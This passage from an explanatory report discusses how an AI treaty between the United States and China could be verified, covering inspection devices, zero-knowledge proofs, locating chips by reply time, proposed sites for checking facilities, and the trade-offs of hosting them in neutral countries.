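Optical splitters for the fastest links inside a data centre also need testing under realistic conditions. Inspectors could check inference by recording only the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips. For training, they might need to record the much heavier traffic between chips, so the splitter tests will affect how soon they can verify training.

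The agreed yes-or-no result has a precedent in nuclear inspection. Engineers have built devices that analyse radiation from a warhead and show the inspector only whether it passes, not the measurements. Doing the same for AI requires a much more complicated computer.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually offer a purely mathematical alternative. They let an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. One system, zkLLM, can prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, 100 chips could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, China could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules. An American operator could produce the proofs at home, without sending secrets to a neutral country. But frontier models are far larger, and current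 systems don't reproduce exactly how AI chips round numbers.

Harack and colleagues think developers could design and install separate recording devices in as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new AI chips with built-in verification would take years. Few people work on these problems. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a workshop to plan the research drew about 40 participants.

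### Locating a chip by its reply time

Inspectors could use location verification between visits to check that chips haven't moved. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a message, the signal travelled for at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within 200 km of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Each measurement therefore gives a maximum distance, and measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

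A maximum distance of 200 km is not very precise for a chip that is supposed to be in Switzerland. A circle of that radius around Zurich contains Stuttgart, in Germany, but not Geneva. A half-millisecond reply would reduce the distance to 50 km, which still reaches across the German border. Cable detours and network equipment also add delays, and every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

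This precision is often enough to enforce export controls, for example by showing whether a chip bought for Norway is now in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location reports could help owners prove that they haven't passed chips on to restricted buyers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* separates keeping chips out of restricted countries from the broader problem of locating them reliably for every purpose, which still has unresolved issues. It emphasises that the method lets owners prove a claim about their chips but doesn't let outsiders monitor what the chips do.

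A short reply time doesn't prove who controls the chip or show what it is computing. A customer in Beijing or Washington can use a chip in Zurich over an ordinary internet connection, so the chip's location won't show whether a data centre is following the American export rule on Chinese customers. The reply locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, and a thief who had extracted the key could answer from another machine. The check would also miss undeclared chips in the same building, even a thousand of them, because they would not reply.

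Inspectors who can enter the building would learn more by counting the chips and watching the doors, but they could also use reply times to check individual servers. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya proposes filling a server's memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it without warning. Quick enough replies would show that the data is still in the server's own memory, which leaves no room to hide other work. Researchers have not yet shown that they can use reply times to tell one server's memory from another's over a data centre's network.

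### Where the main proposals put the sites

Most detailed plans for a deal between the United States and China would have data centres inspected on each country's own territory. MIRI's draft treaty would give each member 120 days to declare every cluster in its territory more powerful than 16 H100s and, if necessary, move it to a monitored site. Inspectors would have to be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft allows the treaty's technical body to organise recomputation but doesn't specify where it would take place.

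The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a similar arrangement with a different aim in Plan A, part of its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the two countries would keep developing AI at a jointly agreed speed and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says both would move their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could inspect them. He describes the two countries watching "each other's data centers", so each country's whitesites would presumably be on its own soil. Other countries could later receive data centres as a reward for joining, but the plan doesn't depend on their neutrality. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts that it could take longer, which would make the plan riskier and more expensive.

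| Proposal | Where the AI work runs | Where the checks take place | Who holds the AI chips if the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's system | Owner's site | Sealed room at the owner's site | Owner |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Declared sites in each member's territory | Mainly at those sites | Owner |
| Plan A | Licensed sites, apparently at home | At those sites | Owner |
| Harack and colleagues, small version | Owner's site | Neutral facility | Owner |
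| Harack and colleagues, large version | Neutral data centre | Same data centre | Host country |

None of these arrangements detects chips that a government has hidden at home. Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Assuming the world has the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s and China holds 10% of them, China would have about 26,000 if it hid the other 1.5% of its share. Those could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 11 hours. A run of that size is slightly smaller than those behind leading models in 2025, so breaking the limit once might gain China little. Plan A calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

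To find hidden sites, states would have to rely on intelligence, sales records and satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect banned training runs or data centres. Some of these methods need little or no access granted by the suspected state. Satellite images are already useful for checking company announcements. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with official timelines, permits and company statements, and found inconsistencies.

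The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues proposed could make the location of monitored sites less important. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of treaty that could use such chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips would provide evidence of what they had computed, and the states would decide how to respond to a breach. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would themselves enforce the agreed rules. In principle this would work as well in Virginia or Shanghai as in Zurich, but nobody makes such chips yet.

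### What neutral ground adds

If the checking room is in Virginia, the US government controls the area around it and can delay visas for Chinese engineers, refuse to admit their equipment and study any signals that leave the building. China would have the same advantages with a room in Shanghai. In a neutral country, both sides need visas from the host government, and neither controls the streets or the power supply outside.

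In the small version of Harack and colleagues' plan, however, only the checking happens on neutral ground. The recorders stay at the owner's site, where the owner's government keeps its home advantage. If China suspects that the Americans have run a hidden cable past its recorder in Virginia, fair checks in Zurich won't help, because the hidden traffic never gets there. To remove the home advantage from the recording as well, the countries would have to move the AI work itself to neutral ground.

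Harack and colleagues see several benefits in that larger version. The data could be checked inside the building, and there would be fewer sites to inspect. Above all, each country would have something to lose by leaving the agreement, because its chips would be in another country's territory. They suggest that rivals could move compute to neutral countries gradually and at the same rate, so that each step reassured both sides.

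The deposit would lose its value quickly, though. Suppose each country moved a fifth of its chips to neutral ground and then added new chips only at home. If a country's total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, the deposit would be about 3% of the total after two years. Countries would have to keep sending new chips abroad for the threat of losing them to matter.

The main drawback of neutral ground is that the rival states must trust a third party. Harack and colleagues admit that a host can always seize a facility by force, whoever guards it. After the Crypto AG affair, China would also have reason to suspect Swiss intelligence of secretly helping the Americans, and the United States might have similar doubts about a host that China preferred.

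Both countries would also have to send their secrets to the neutral facility. In Cankaya's design, not even encrypted copies leave the owner's site, but every monitored data centre needs its own checking room, where a hostile computer handles model weights and customers' questions. Guarding dozens of these rooms perfectly may be harder than guarding a single neutral facility, so Cankaya's draft also considers a smaller number of shared rooms. But an intruder at the neutral facility could steal both countries' secrets at once.

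A neutral site may also be easier to attack. Large declared sites are easier to watch and, in a crisis, to strike, which MIRI's draft treats as an advantage because it discourages members from breaking the agreement. But this vulnerability could worry the Swiss, because if a campus near Zurich held much of the two powers' AI capacity, either might destroy it during a crisis to stop the other from using it.

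The small version is much easier to recommend. Cankaya estimates that a checking room might need only three racks of computers, because it handles a tiny sample of the work. A room of that size would probably stay below the limit of about 760 H100s that the American export rule sets for Chinese customers. Switzerland would gain little by seizing it, and the rivals could build a second one in a country that China trusted more. Harack and colleagues argue that with several facilities in different countries, no host could demand concessions by threatening a shutdown.

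A neutral country could help without providing the site. Cankaya's design needs a third computer from a party that neither rival controls, and a neutral country could supply it, along with engineers to maintain it, for checking rooms in Virginia and Shanghai. The rivals would give up equal access to the building but would avoid moving secrets abroad. This might also be quicker to arrange, since they would need to agree on a few machines and experts rather than a building, a treaty and a police force.

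If the rivals build a shared facility abroad, they will need a plan in case the host or an attacker breaks in. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or even destroy every data-storing device there without asking the other. For a checking room this is a cheap precaution, because the original data are still at home and the two sides can replace three racks of computers. At a shared training campus, either government could use the same right to destroy billions of dollars' worth of the other's chips.
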